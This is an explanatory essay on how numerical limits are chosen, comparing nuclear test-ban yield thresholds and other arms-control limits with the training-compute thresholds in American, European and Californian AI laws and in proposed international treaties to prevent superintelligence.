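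Holmes asked only that a line should not be very wide of any reasonable mark. For blood alcohol, evidence helps apply that test. American limits for ordinary adult drivers have ranged from 0.15 to 0.05 over eighty years, a factor of three, and a limit of 0.50 would be plainly wrong because many people would die before reaching it. The EU's and California's compute thresholds differ by a factor of ten, and there is no record of harm to show that either is wide of the mark. A court following Holmes would probably uphold both, but only because nobody yet knows what a reasonable threshold would be.

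## Have exact limits worked in arms treaties?

Police and courts enforce drink-driving limits, but a state that exceeds a limit in an arms treaty rarely faces a judge, so its rivals have to decide for themselves whether it cheated and how to respond. If tiny differences make exact limits unworkable, the problem should appear in arms treaties, where a dispute over a few per cent could give either side an excuse to withdraw.

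The closest precedent for a limit on AI training is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974. It banned underground nuclear weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons (equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT), about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Yields vary continuously, and weapon designers learn practically nothing from a 151-kiloton test that they would not learn from a 149-kiloton one.

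### How the superpowers chose 150 kilotons

Negotiators finished the text of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty before anyone had settled the limit. The Soviet delegate Roland Timerbaev (2007) recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that officials printed the text on special treaty paper and left a gap for the number, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev were to fill in at their Moscow summit.

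Accounts conflict on how they arrived at 150 kilotons. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the head of the US arms-control agency recommended 75 and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the offer to 150 at the defense secretary's insistence. Ten years later, a former Kissinger aide told Timerbaev that the American military had wanted 600 and that Kissinger had brought the figure down to 200 and then 150. The American record of the summit, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, covers only the end of the bargaining, when Kissinger reported a proposal for a single limit of 150 and Brezhnev accepted it as "a big concession".

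Van der Vink and Paine think Washington chose the 150-kiloton limit mainly because it hardly affected American weapons programmes. It also removed a possible Soviet advantage, since large explosions in Nevada caused damage in Las Vegas while the Soviets could test on a remote Arctic island. A limit of 140 or 160 would have served both purposes, and nobody in these accounts calculated that danger begins at 150. The Soviet ministries had first wanted a schedule allowing one or two explosions above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on for smaller yields. Timerbaev's delegation dropped the idea, partly because it would have required stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept.

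Some American officials saw little value in a limit this high. A few months before the summit, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt warned Kissinger in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* that a limit of around 140 kilotons would be an "international laughing matter" without a firm commitment to lower it. The limit also took effect only in 1976, and in *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*, Kissinger (1974) had already ordered a programme to complete all essential larger tests by then. Still, the limit covered tests of a size the two countries had been conducting, with 25 above 150 kilotons between 1969 and 1973 by Timerbaev's figures.

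### Measuring a bomb from another continent

Each government had to judge the other's tests from abroad. An explosion sends waves through the Earth, and analysts average the readings of many seismic stations to get its magnitude, M. They relate that to the yield with the formula

M = A + B log q + bias correction

where q is the yield in kilotons, A and B are constants worked out from explosions of known yield, and the last term adjusts for the rock under the test site.

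The negotiators could have limited seismic magnitude, which is easier to measure than yield. The National Academies' *Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that the Eisenhower administration proposed a limit of 4.75 in 1960. But bombs of very different yields can produce the same magnitude. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt estimated that a limit of 4.5 would allow 5 kilotons in hard rock and 50 in soft rock, and would reward anyone who muffled a test by setting it off in a cavity. The 1974 treaty limited yield instead, and under a protocol, each side was to supply geological data and the yields of two explosions from each distinct test area. Lawmakers face a similar choice with AI between limiting compute and limiting capabilities.

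American analysts thought their yield estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of their estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. If the errors are random, independent, and equally likely to be too high or too low, the chances of a test appearing legal are as follows.

| True yield (kilotons) | Chance that one test reads 150 or less | Chance that three such tests all do |
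|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50% | 13% |
| 160 | 43% | 8% |
| 200 | 21% | 0.9% |
| 300 | 2.5% | under 0.01% |

Half of all tests at exactly the legal limit would look like violations. A government could easily conduct one test of 160 kilotons without being caught, but it would gain almost nothing. Several tests large enough to be useful would probably produce some suspicious readings. Van der Vink and Paine report that the Nixon and Ford administrations accepted the factor-of-two uncertainty because they expected to detect any sustained cheating and thought a single undetected breach would bring little military advantage.

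Random errors average out over many tests, but a bias in the formula does not. The rock deep beneath Nevada is hot and absorbs seismic waves, while the rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is colder and transmits them well. American analysts had based their formula largely on tests in Nevada. When the United States set off an 80-kiloton bomb on an Alaskan island in 1965, the formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

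### Permission to be slightly wrong

Bomb designers could not predict yields exactly either. In spring 1974 the Soviets suggested an understanding about "mistakes". *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, reproduces what the two sides agreed: one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, but either side could demand consultations about them.

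They did not define "slight". Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser, instructed the American ambassador in Moscow not to commit to any permissible size of breach (*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*). If the ambassador had agreed to ten kilotons, the practical limit would have become 160 and the two sides could have argued about 161. The edge of any grey zone raises the same problem. The vague edge was tolerable here because a doubtful test would lead first to a conversation. Scowcroft also confirmed that the United States would design tests for yields of up to 150 kilotons, so some of its own explosions were likely to come out slightly above the limit.

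### A decade of accusations

After the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above it. The next year, its scientific panel conceded that the formula needed a correction for geology, but recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. If Soviet rock made every explosion look three times as large, half the correction would still leave estimates too high by a factor of √3, because magnitude is logarithmic. A legal test of 150 kilotons would then look like one of about 260.

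From 1981 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* supported the accusations, arguing that Soviet yields nearly doubled within a year of a change that had halved American estimates. This could mean Moscow was testing up to the highest yield that the American formula would count as compliant. The Defense Department also told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might have been 300, although a 300-kiloton test had only about a one in 40 chance of giving such a low reading. In 1988 the director of the arms-control agency testified that the United States called violations "likely" because it could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt.

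The seismic evidence is consistent with Soviet compliance. With the best estimate of the geological bias, a few Soviet tests still appear to exceed 150 kilotons, but no more than random error would produce. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. Van der Vink and Paine blame the dispute on politics, since the institutions that judged whether the United States could verify such treaties themselves opposed further limits on testing. Paine also had a stake in the dispute, as he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up seismic stations around the Soviet test site.

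In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure one of its tests. In Nevada, the Americans demonstrated their preferred method, CORRTEX, which uses an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. CORRTEX put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismologists had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. American officials declared the test legal and said neither side had a problem with it. The high reading was within CORRTEX's stated error of 30%, and American officials had now seen how a legal test could look like a violation.

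A new protocol in 1990 provided for on-site inspection of tests with a planned yield above 35 kilotons, and for yield measurements by methods such as CORRTEX above 50 kilotons. Foreign inspectors would therefore be present at tests well below the 150-kiloton limit. There was little opportunity to see how well the protocol worked, because the Soviet Union conducted its last nuclear test in October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty entered into force.

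### Kilograms and kilometres

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses numbers differently when it checks that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. It plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount with which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. The figure, which allows for losses in manufacture, is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and a skilled designer could use less. But a state that diverts 7 kg of plutonium to a weapon has still broken its promise. The number only determines how closely inspectors look, so the neighbouring-cases objection has little force against it.

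In the Missile Technology Control Regime, founded in 1987, exporting countries agreed to a strong presumption against selling rockets that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. The weight was an estimate for a simple early nuclear warhead, and the distance was based on the smallest regions where a country might use one. Manufacturers soon offered missiles just below these limits. Russia advertised the export version of its Iskander with a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg. A missile also flies farther with a lighter warhead. China advertised its M-11 at about 280 km, but with a payload well above 500 kg. After American sanctions over M-11 transfers to Pakistan, China accepted in 1994 that a missile's "inherent capability" counted, regardless of its advertised range. AI regulators would need a similar rule for models that score much higher when run with different software.

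The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. The Soviets gave up the SS-23, which they rated at only 400 km, because the Americans thought it could fly 500. The treaty later collapsed over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. The United States alleged that its range was well over 500 km, while Russia said in 2019 that it was 480 km, 4% below the limit. American intelligence officials said Russia had first tested the missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then at shorter ranges from a mobile one. The treaty's regular inspections had ended in 2001, and displaying the missile on the ground, as Russia offered to do, could not prove how far it flew. The United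 States withdrew in August 2019.

### Why zero is easier to find

The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to explain why enemies who cannot negotiate still observe some limits, such as not using gas on the battlefields of the Second World War or nuclear weapons in Korea. In *Arms and Influence*, which Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) excerpts at length, he argued that each side has to guess which limit the other will recognise. "No gas" is an obvious candidate, but "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom, and two enemies are unlikely to guess the same answers. Schelling also asked why a limit of ten nuclear weapons should not be eleven, or a hundred. A focal point is an option that people choose because each expects the others to choose it. When Schelling asked people where they would meet a stranger in New York if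 the two could not confer, many picked Grand Central Station.

A difference in kind can serve as a focal point even when the underlying quantity is continuous. Schelling (2005) pointed out in *An Astonishing Sixty Years* that by about 1960 engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, so yield alone no longer separated the two. Governments still treated even the smallest nuclear weapon as forbidden because they feared that once anyone used one, there would be no natural stopping place. Each year without nuclear war also strengthened the expectation that nobody would start one.

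Even the line between nuclear and conventional weapons is vulnerable. In 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles called the distinction false and wanted to remove the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Schelling warned that someone like Dulles might deliberately cross a line when it hardly matters, to make it easier to cross when it does. Many arms controllers opposed using nuclear explosions to dig canals or generate electricity, partly because harmless uses would get people used to them.

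Schelling's argument mainly concerns unwritten limits. He accepted that governments with enough time and lawyers could agree on almost any line across Korea, and noted that lines of latitude are useful because they are "on everybody's map". A number in a treaty can become just as widely recognized. During the 1980s the superpowers argued about whether Soviet tests exceeded 150 kilotons, but they did not have to reargue why the limit was 150 rather than 160.

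### From 150 kilotons to none

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", whatever its size. Several nuclear powers had first wanted to exempt small tests. The Americans favoured a limit of about two kilograms of TNT equivalent, the Russians ten tonnes and the French more than a hundred tonnes. They could not agree and settled on zero, much as Schelling's argument would predict. The treaty has never entered into force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Even so, only North Korea openly conducted nuclear tests between 1999 and 2025.

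A limit of zero also needed interpreting. Weapons scientists use chemical explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Some atoms split anyway, so a ban on every release of nuclear energy would be impossible to obey. The treaty does not define "nuclear explosion", but the United States regards these "subcritical" experiments as legal and any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, as a violation. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard, which Russia denied. Seismic stations abroad could not settle the dispute because they cannot distinguish a chain reaction with the energy of a few kilograms of TNT from the chemical explosion that sets it off.

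Governments could detect every explosion that mattered under the 150-kiloton limit and argued only about its size. With a zero limit, they may disagree about whether a nuclear explosion happened at all. A zero limit is easier to agree on and to defend in public, but harder to verify when a suspected explosion is very small.

### What an AI treaty could borrow

A limit of zero on training compute would ban all AI, so a treaty that restricts training has to set a number above zero, as proposed treaties do. The advantage Schelling described applies only to distinct acts, such as giving an AI authority to launch nuclear weapons.

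An AI treaty could easily copy the early triggers of the 1990 protocol. If it banned training runs above 10^26 operations, inspections could begin at about 3 × 10^25, the same ratio as the 50-kiloton trigger to the 150-kiloton limit. Even if training compute kept growing 4.1-fold a year, the industry would take about nine months to get from one figure to the other. The superpowers also applied the 150-kiloton limit to peaceful explosions, and allowed observers to check each blast in a group whose total exceeded the limit. Inspectors could likewise check whether several supposedly separate training runs were really one.

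AI developers need less allowance for slight breaches. A bomb's designers learn its exact yield only after it explodes, whereas a developer can stop training when the compute count approaches the limit. Most good-faith disputes would be about what to count. States would still benefit from agreeing to consult each other first about small discrepancies.

The superpowers also had little to gain from small violations, just as a developer would gain little from exceeding a compute limit by 2%. But the superpowers' limit became easier to accept as missiles grew more accurate and large warheads mattered less. Competition pushes AI developers towards training runs many times larger, so they would have much more reason to evade a limit altogether.

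The hardest feature of arms treaties to copy for AI is the ability to detect violations from abroad. Seismic stations around the world can pick up a 150-kiloton explosion, but a training run produces no comparable signal, and a data centre may use the same chips for permitted work. An AI treaty would therefore need inspections or chip monitoring from the start. Without them, it would be more likely to break down over a large violation that one side alleged and the other denied, as the INF Treaty did, than over a model 2% above the limit.

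## How were the numbers in AI laws chosen?

When officials have explained the numbers in AI laws, they have mostly cited the models that existed at the time rather than the point where harm begins. They set some limits just above every known model and others just low enough to include the largest. This reasoning justifies a number's rough size but not its exact value, as with the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests.

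### The American 10^26

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set the threshold for its large-model reporting rule by the number of computing operations, but when the rule came out in October 2023, a senior official told reporters that it "only applies above a threshold of capability". MeriTalk reported that the official also said the rule would not catch systems "trained by graduate students or even professors" or, as far as the official knew, anything then on the market.

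According to TIME (2023), an official told Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, the other half of the reasoning, which was that the next generation of leading models would probably cross the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, the most capable public model of the day, took about a fifth of 10^26 operations. The compute used in training was doubling every six months, and at that rate a fivefold increase takes about fourteen months. The first model known to have passed 10^26, xAI's Grok-3, came out in February 2025, almost sixteen months after the order was issued and a month after President Trump revoked it.

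10^26 was quite a good forecast of model size, but it was never an estimate of danger. Senator Wiener came closer to estimating danger when he defended the same number in SB 1047 on the grounds that tests of existing models had given no cause for alarm. But the largest of those models, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, was trained with about 5 × 10^25 operations, by Epoch AI's estimates. Nobody had tested a model between that figure and 10^26, so his argument, taken strictly, supports a limit about half as high.

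Biden's order also set a limit of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as the genetic code of viruses. The wish to spare existing chatbots doesn't explain why this limit is a thousand times lower than the general one. A specialised biological model could arguably be dangerous at a smaller size, but that doesn't establish how much lower the limit should be. A US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese technology, in force since January 2025, sets its biological limit only ten times lower than its general one. It prohibits certain deals involving AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the data are mainly biological. In *Beyond FLOPs*, a legal commentary, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn complain that neither American nor European regulators have elaborated on the reasons for their thresholds.

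### Europe's 10^25 and GPT-4

The AI Act had no compute threshold when the European Commission proposed it in 2021. Lawmakers added one during the negotiations that ended in December 2023. The Commission says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and estimates that training a model of that size costs tens of millions of euros. In another explanation, which Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn quote, the Commission says the capabilities of models above the threshold "are not yet well enough understood".

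The Commission was less clear about which models it had in mind. TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time* reports that officials told journalists the figure was chosen to capture the current generation of frontier models, but also that lawmakers had not considered whether it would apply to GPT-4 or Gemini. These statements are hard to reconcile, because anyone aiming at the frontier in 2023 needed some idea of how much compute GPT-4 had used. Perhaps technical staff supplied a number and the politicians accepted it without asking which products it covered.

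Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, which places it, like Gemini 1.0 Ultra, above the European threshold and below the American one. Most of the tenfold gap between the thresholds comes from a disagreement about whom to regulate and when. The EU wanted to regulate the best models already on sale, and the US wanted to wait for the next ones. They could have made these choices while agreeing on how dangerous a model becomes at a given size.

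Biden's order covered "integer or floating-point operations", while the AI Act mentions only floating-point ones. A developer that trained a model partly with integer arithmetic could argue that those operations do not count under the Act.

### Small models and modified ones

In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines that use a much lower number, 10^23, to indicate which models count as general-purpose. Providers of these models have lighter duties, such as adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of their training data.

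Commission experts looked at eight reference models, which had used between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations, as described in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. One can check the lowest figure with a standard approximation:

C = 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Model A had 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22. Model H had only a billion parameters, but its developer trained it for 370,000 chip-hours, and it used almost nine times as much compute. The smaller model is therefore above 10^23 and the larger one below it.

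These examples, which PPC Land thinks validate the threshold, show that 10^23 is about the right order of magnitude for a small language model, but 2 × 10^23 would fit them just as well. The threshold is meant to identify a kind of product, not a level of danger, so choosing it doesn't require evidence of harm.

The guidelines also cover companies that modify another company's model. Under the Commission's consultation draft, a company that used more than a third of 10^25 operations to modify a systemic-risk model would have been presumed to be the provider of a new one, with all the duties that follow. Out-Law News reported that the EU's AI Office knew of no modification that large, so the one-third rule, like the American 10^26 threshold, started above everything then in use. California's SB 1047 had used nearly the same fraction. It treated a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned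 it (trained it further) with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, or 30% of the bill's main limit.

The compute used to modify a model, measured as a fraction of the compute originally used to train it, is a rough guide to how much the model has changed. A little extra training can remove a model's safeguards, while much more may only teach it another language. The Commission's research centre has published an outside proposal to classify modified models by changes in their behaviour instead. This would be closer to the real concern but would require testing each model.

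### Dollars instead of operations

SB 1047 combined its compute threshold with a minimum training cost of $100 million. In 2024 the two conditions probably covered mostly the same models. The Commission's estimate of tens of millions of euros for 10^25 operations implies hundreds of millions for 10^26. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's", which suggests a lower figure. If he meant $30 million and Epoch AI is right that the model used 3.6 × 10^25 operations, then 10^26 operations would have cost about $83 million at the same rate.

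The cost condition would have mattered more as computing got cheaper. Once 10^26 operations cost $50 million, a developer could have performed them without being covered by the bill. The $100 million figure would therefore have protected smaller companies from a fixed compute limit, but it would also have exempted models that the limit was meant to cover.

Governor Newsom objected in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones or more so. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which again defines a frontier model by 10^26 operations. The biggest change was in developers' duties, as SB 53 relies mainly on making them publish their safety plans. Anthropic endorsed it and called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point". In California, at least, the bargaining seems to have been less about the number than about what would happen to developers that crossed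 it.

SB 53 replaced SB 1047's test of a model's cost with a test of the company's revenue. Every developer of a frontier model has some obligations, but the heavier ones apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act originally had a $100 million cost test like SB 1047's, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe. Its main duties now apply to developers with over $500 million in revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026. New York seems to have changed its test to match California, not because it reassessed the risk.

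A company's revenue is a reasonable measure of whether it can afford compliance staff, but a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A start-up with billions in investment and no sales could train a model with far more than 10^26 operations and still avoid the heavier duties. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" and that further legislation may then be needed.

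### How many models the numbers catch

In a list that runs to mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models that it estimates used at least 10^25 operations, and it could not rule out another 22. Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26. They are Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, which Epoch AI labels speculative. A more recent Epoch AI summary lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26. Epoch AI counts all versions built on one training run as a single model, so a regulator who counted each release would get a higher total.

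Most of these figures are rough, because few developers publish enough information to calculate them directly. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. It infers many of the others from test scores, a method that was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tried it on models of known size. Six of the 33 have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, so an error of that size could easily mean they are below the limit. The most awkward case is Inflection-2.5, whose developer said it had used 40% of GPT-4's compute. By Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24, which is below the limit. Epoch AI included it anyway because it assumed the model had used at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor. This uncertainty is a much bigger problem for outsiders than for regulators, who can demand the developer's own records.

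The totals should grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its alternative scenarios for 2027 ranged from 10 to 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European limit by the end of 2028.

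Such forecasts depend on the largest training runs continuing to grow, but for a while their growth stopped. AI companies ran short of chips and found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains. During such a pause, models can keep getting more capable while hardly any new ones cross 10^26.

The growing number of models above the threshold is a problem if the threshold is meant to identify the frontier. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends using compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. By mid-2025 the European threshold already covered more than that, including several, such as the original GPT-4, that were no longer near the frontier. The Commission has the power to change the threshold.

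### Compute as a first filter

All of these compute limits assume that training compute tracks something worth regulating, which researchers dispute. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, divides researchers into three camps: those who favour compute thresholds if lawmakers design them well, those who would avoid them, and those who would use compute only alongside measures more closely tied to risk.

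Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler are in the first camp. They treat compute as an initial filter that identifies models deserving a closer look, and leave the choice of safeguards to later tests. The case for this is largely practical. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that compute can be predicted before training and verified by regulators afterwards, and that no developer can build a leading model without it. Because large amounts of compute are expensive, a threshold also keeps students and small firms outside the law's reach. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, call compute the best proxy available before a model's release and say that the alternatives meet these practical requirements less well.

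Sara Hooker, in the second camp, called compute thresholds as currently implemented "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable. Gains in efficiency alone can change it quickly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* includes one estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. On that estimate, a developer in December 2026 would need only a sixteenth of the compute needed in December 2023 to reach the same performance, or about 6 × 10^23 operations instead of 10^25.

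Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, further weakens the link between compute and ability. The small model can acquire much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. New York's legislators addressed this by including distilled models in the RAISE Act, though SB 53 had not covered them.

Some of the disagreement is about which compute to count. Estimates of training compute often include only the final pretraining run. Under the AI Act, the total also includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, so the same model can be below 10^25 by the first method and above it by the second. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all compute that contributes directly to the finished model's parameters, unless a specific exception applies. They also concede that the correlation between pretraining compute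 and capability has weakened.

The largest gap concerns inference, the computation used to run a model after training. Users can get more out of a model by, for example, letting it attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the AI Act, Biden's revoked order and Britain's emerging voluntary code, and found no provision on inference in any of them. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a model that makes many attempts. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but the second model would have used a tenth of the training compute that triggers the European presumption.

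Legislators could not fix this by adding inference compute to the total. A popular chatbot may use far more compute to answer its users than its developer used to train it, and most of that reflects how many people ask it routine questions. The relevant quantity is how much compute someone can devote to a single hard problem, which is up to the user and can change after the developer releases the model.

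Even Ansari thinks training thresholds are useful for initial screening. The remaining dispute is about screening mistakes. If a threshold catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some unnecessary testing, but if it misses a dangerous one, the law may never require anyone to test it. Heim and Koessler's position is therefore strongest where regulators can also designate models below the threshold, as the European Commission can. Hooker's criticism has more force under SB 53, which has no comparable way to cover small but dangerous models.

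After his veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025), calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and says that lawmakers should first decide what a policy is for. A law meant to catch new capabilities before release might count operations, while one meant to track harm to the public might count users. Bommasani's own paper adds a third possibility, thresholds based on properties of the developer, which SB 53 uses for its heavier duties. Figures on actual use may be a better guide to risk than compute, but they are harder to obtain.

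### What 166 experts thought

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of how widely experts share these views. Researchers at the OECD, Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI invited 379 people in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
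|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Thresholds should be justified | 1.42 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems for further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should be defined by training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

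Participants were most divided over whether to define any thresholds by compute. They cared most about verification, which is compute's main strength, yet were lukewarm about compute. Capability thresholds were more popular, with an average of 1.13, but participants also agreed that the limitations of current tests make such thresholds hard to set and evaluate (1.21).

People who worked in the private sector were slightly against using compute to select systems for scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else was in favour (0.79). Companies might know more about how poorly compute predicts risk, or they might dislike being selected. The survey can't separate these explanations, and only about a fifth of participants worked in the private sector. Schuett and colleagues also warn that they never asked directly whether thresholds are a good idea, so their questions may have suggested that thresholds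 are.

The experts wanted reasons for a threshold but could not agree on what would count as a good one. They gave only weak support (0.31) to basing compute thresholds on scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to a model's average performance. Basing them on the compute of existing models was among the least popular of the nine justifications, though officials in Washington and Brussels arrived at 10^26 and 10^25 operations that way. The most popular was a detailed analysis of how a model could cause harm (1.05). But the experts rated it as a basis for capability thresholds, and nobody has yet shown how to convert such an analysis into a number of operations.

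## Where should a ban on training be set when the danger point is unknown?

The AI laws now in force put duties on the developers of large models but let them train models of any size. To prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task), several proposed treaties would forbid training above a fixed amount of compute. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would require, and the proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand.

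The lowest proposed limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a treaty drafted by MIRI researchers, to be led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and a joint technical body could pause a run if the model looked worrying. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats these figures.

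*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives 10^25 as an example of an "initial ceiling", with no lower tier. Crossing it would trigger "higher scrutiny", which sounds like less than a ban. But Koopmanschap also co-wrote *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which lists the same 10^25 as a prohibition.

The highest figure, 10^27, appears in two plans: *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, who had defended California's compute threshold as the best measure available, and *A Narrow Path*, by the campaigner Andrea Miotti and co-authors. *Keep the Future Human* would make developers report their compute for models from 10^25 upwards, and *A Narrow Path* would require a licence from the same level.

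### Does a thousandfold spread make the choice arbitrary?

Miotti has proposed caps at both extremes. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) recommended a global cap of 10^24, which it described as around the size of ChatGPT. The later move to 10^27 does not seem to reflect any loss of urgency, since *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, September 2026) urged governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot". A critic could fairly ask whether the cap rose only because the models on the market had grown.

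A thousandfold difference in where the limit is set matters. MIRI's researchers estimate that a training run of 10^24 operations costs about a million dollars, so at the same price per operation a run of 10^27 would cost about a billion. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the industry would take about five years to go from the smaller run to the larger.

The gap exists partly because the two proposals have different purposes. Aguirre's cap is a backstop against runaway superintelligence. He concedes that a compute limit probably won't prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI) unless it is "quite low", and he would control AGI mainly through licensing and strict liability for harm. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI before it can automate AI research, which they expect before superintelligence, so they need a limit that takes effect sooner.

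Aguirre explains his choice of 10^27 in a single footnote. It was more computation than any model had used at the time, and he acknowledges that better knowledge might justify a higher or lower number. American officials chose 10^26 in much the same way. MIRI's researchers explain their number much more fully.

### Why MIRI chose 10^24

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* starts from the goal of giving the world the most advanced AI possible without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but these are known only after training, when a dangerous model may already be impossible to contain. Governments would also have to control how people run such a model, which the researchers expect to be more invasive than controlling training.

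A numerical limit also avoids a problem with the treaty's definition of superintelligence. The draft defines it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and no inspector could safely test for that ability. The draft therefore assumes that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence needs. Companies use scaling laws to predict how a larger model's loss will fall, but a given loss doesn't correspond to any known ability, such as doing AI research unaided. Scaling laws also assume that training methods and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly. MIRI therefore describes its 10^24 FLOP limit as a gamble that the methods available when the treaty begins cannot produce superintelligence with so little compute.

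The paper recommends caution because the danger point is unknown. It compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff. A driver who knows the cliff is ahead, but not how far away, should brake hard. The comparison works for people who already believe in the cliff, but it makes stopping seem to have almost no downside. A driver who doubts the cliff exists, or who is taking a sick passenger to hospital, has more to consider before braking.

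MIRI thought the frontier models of the time might be close to some dangerous capabilities, though it did not consider the models dangerous in the relevant sense, so it set the limit below those models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, was trained with about 4 × 10^24 operations, and Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by the middle of that year.

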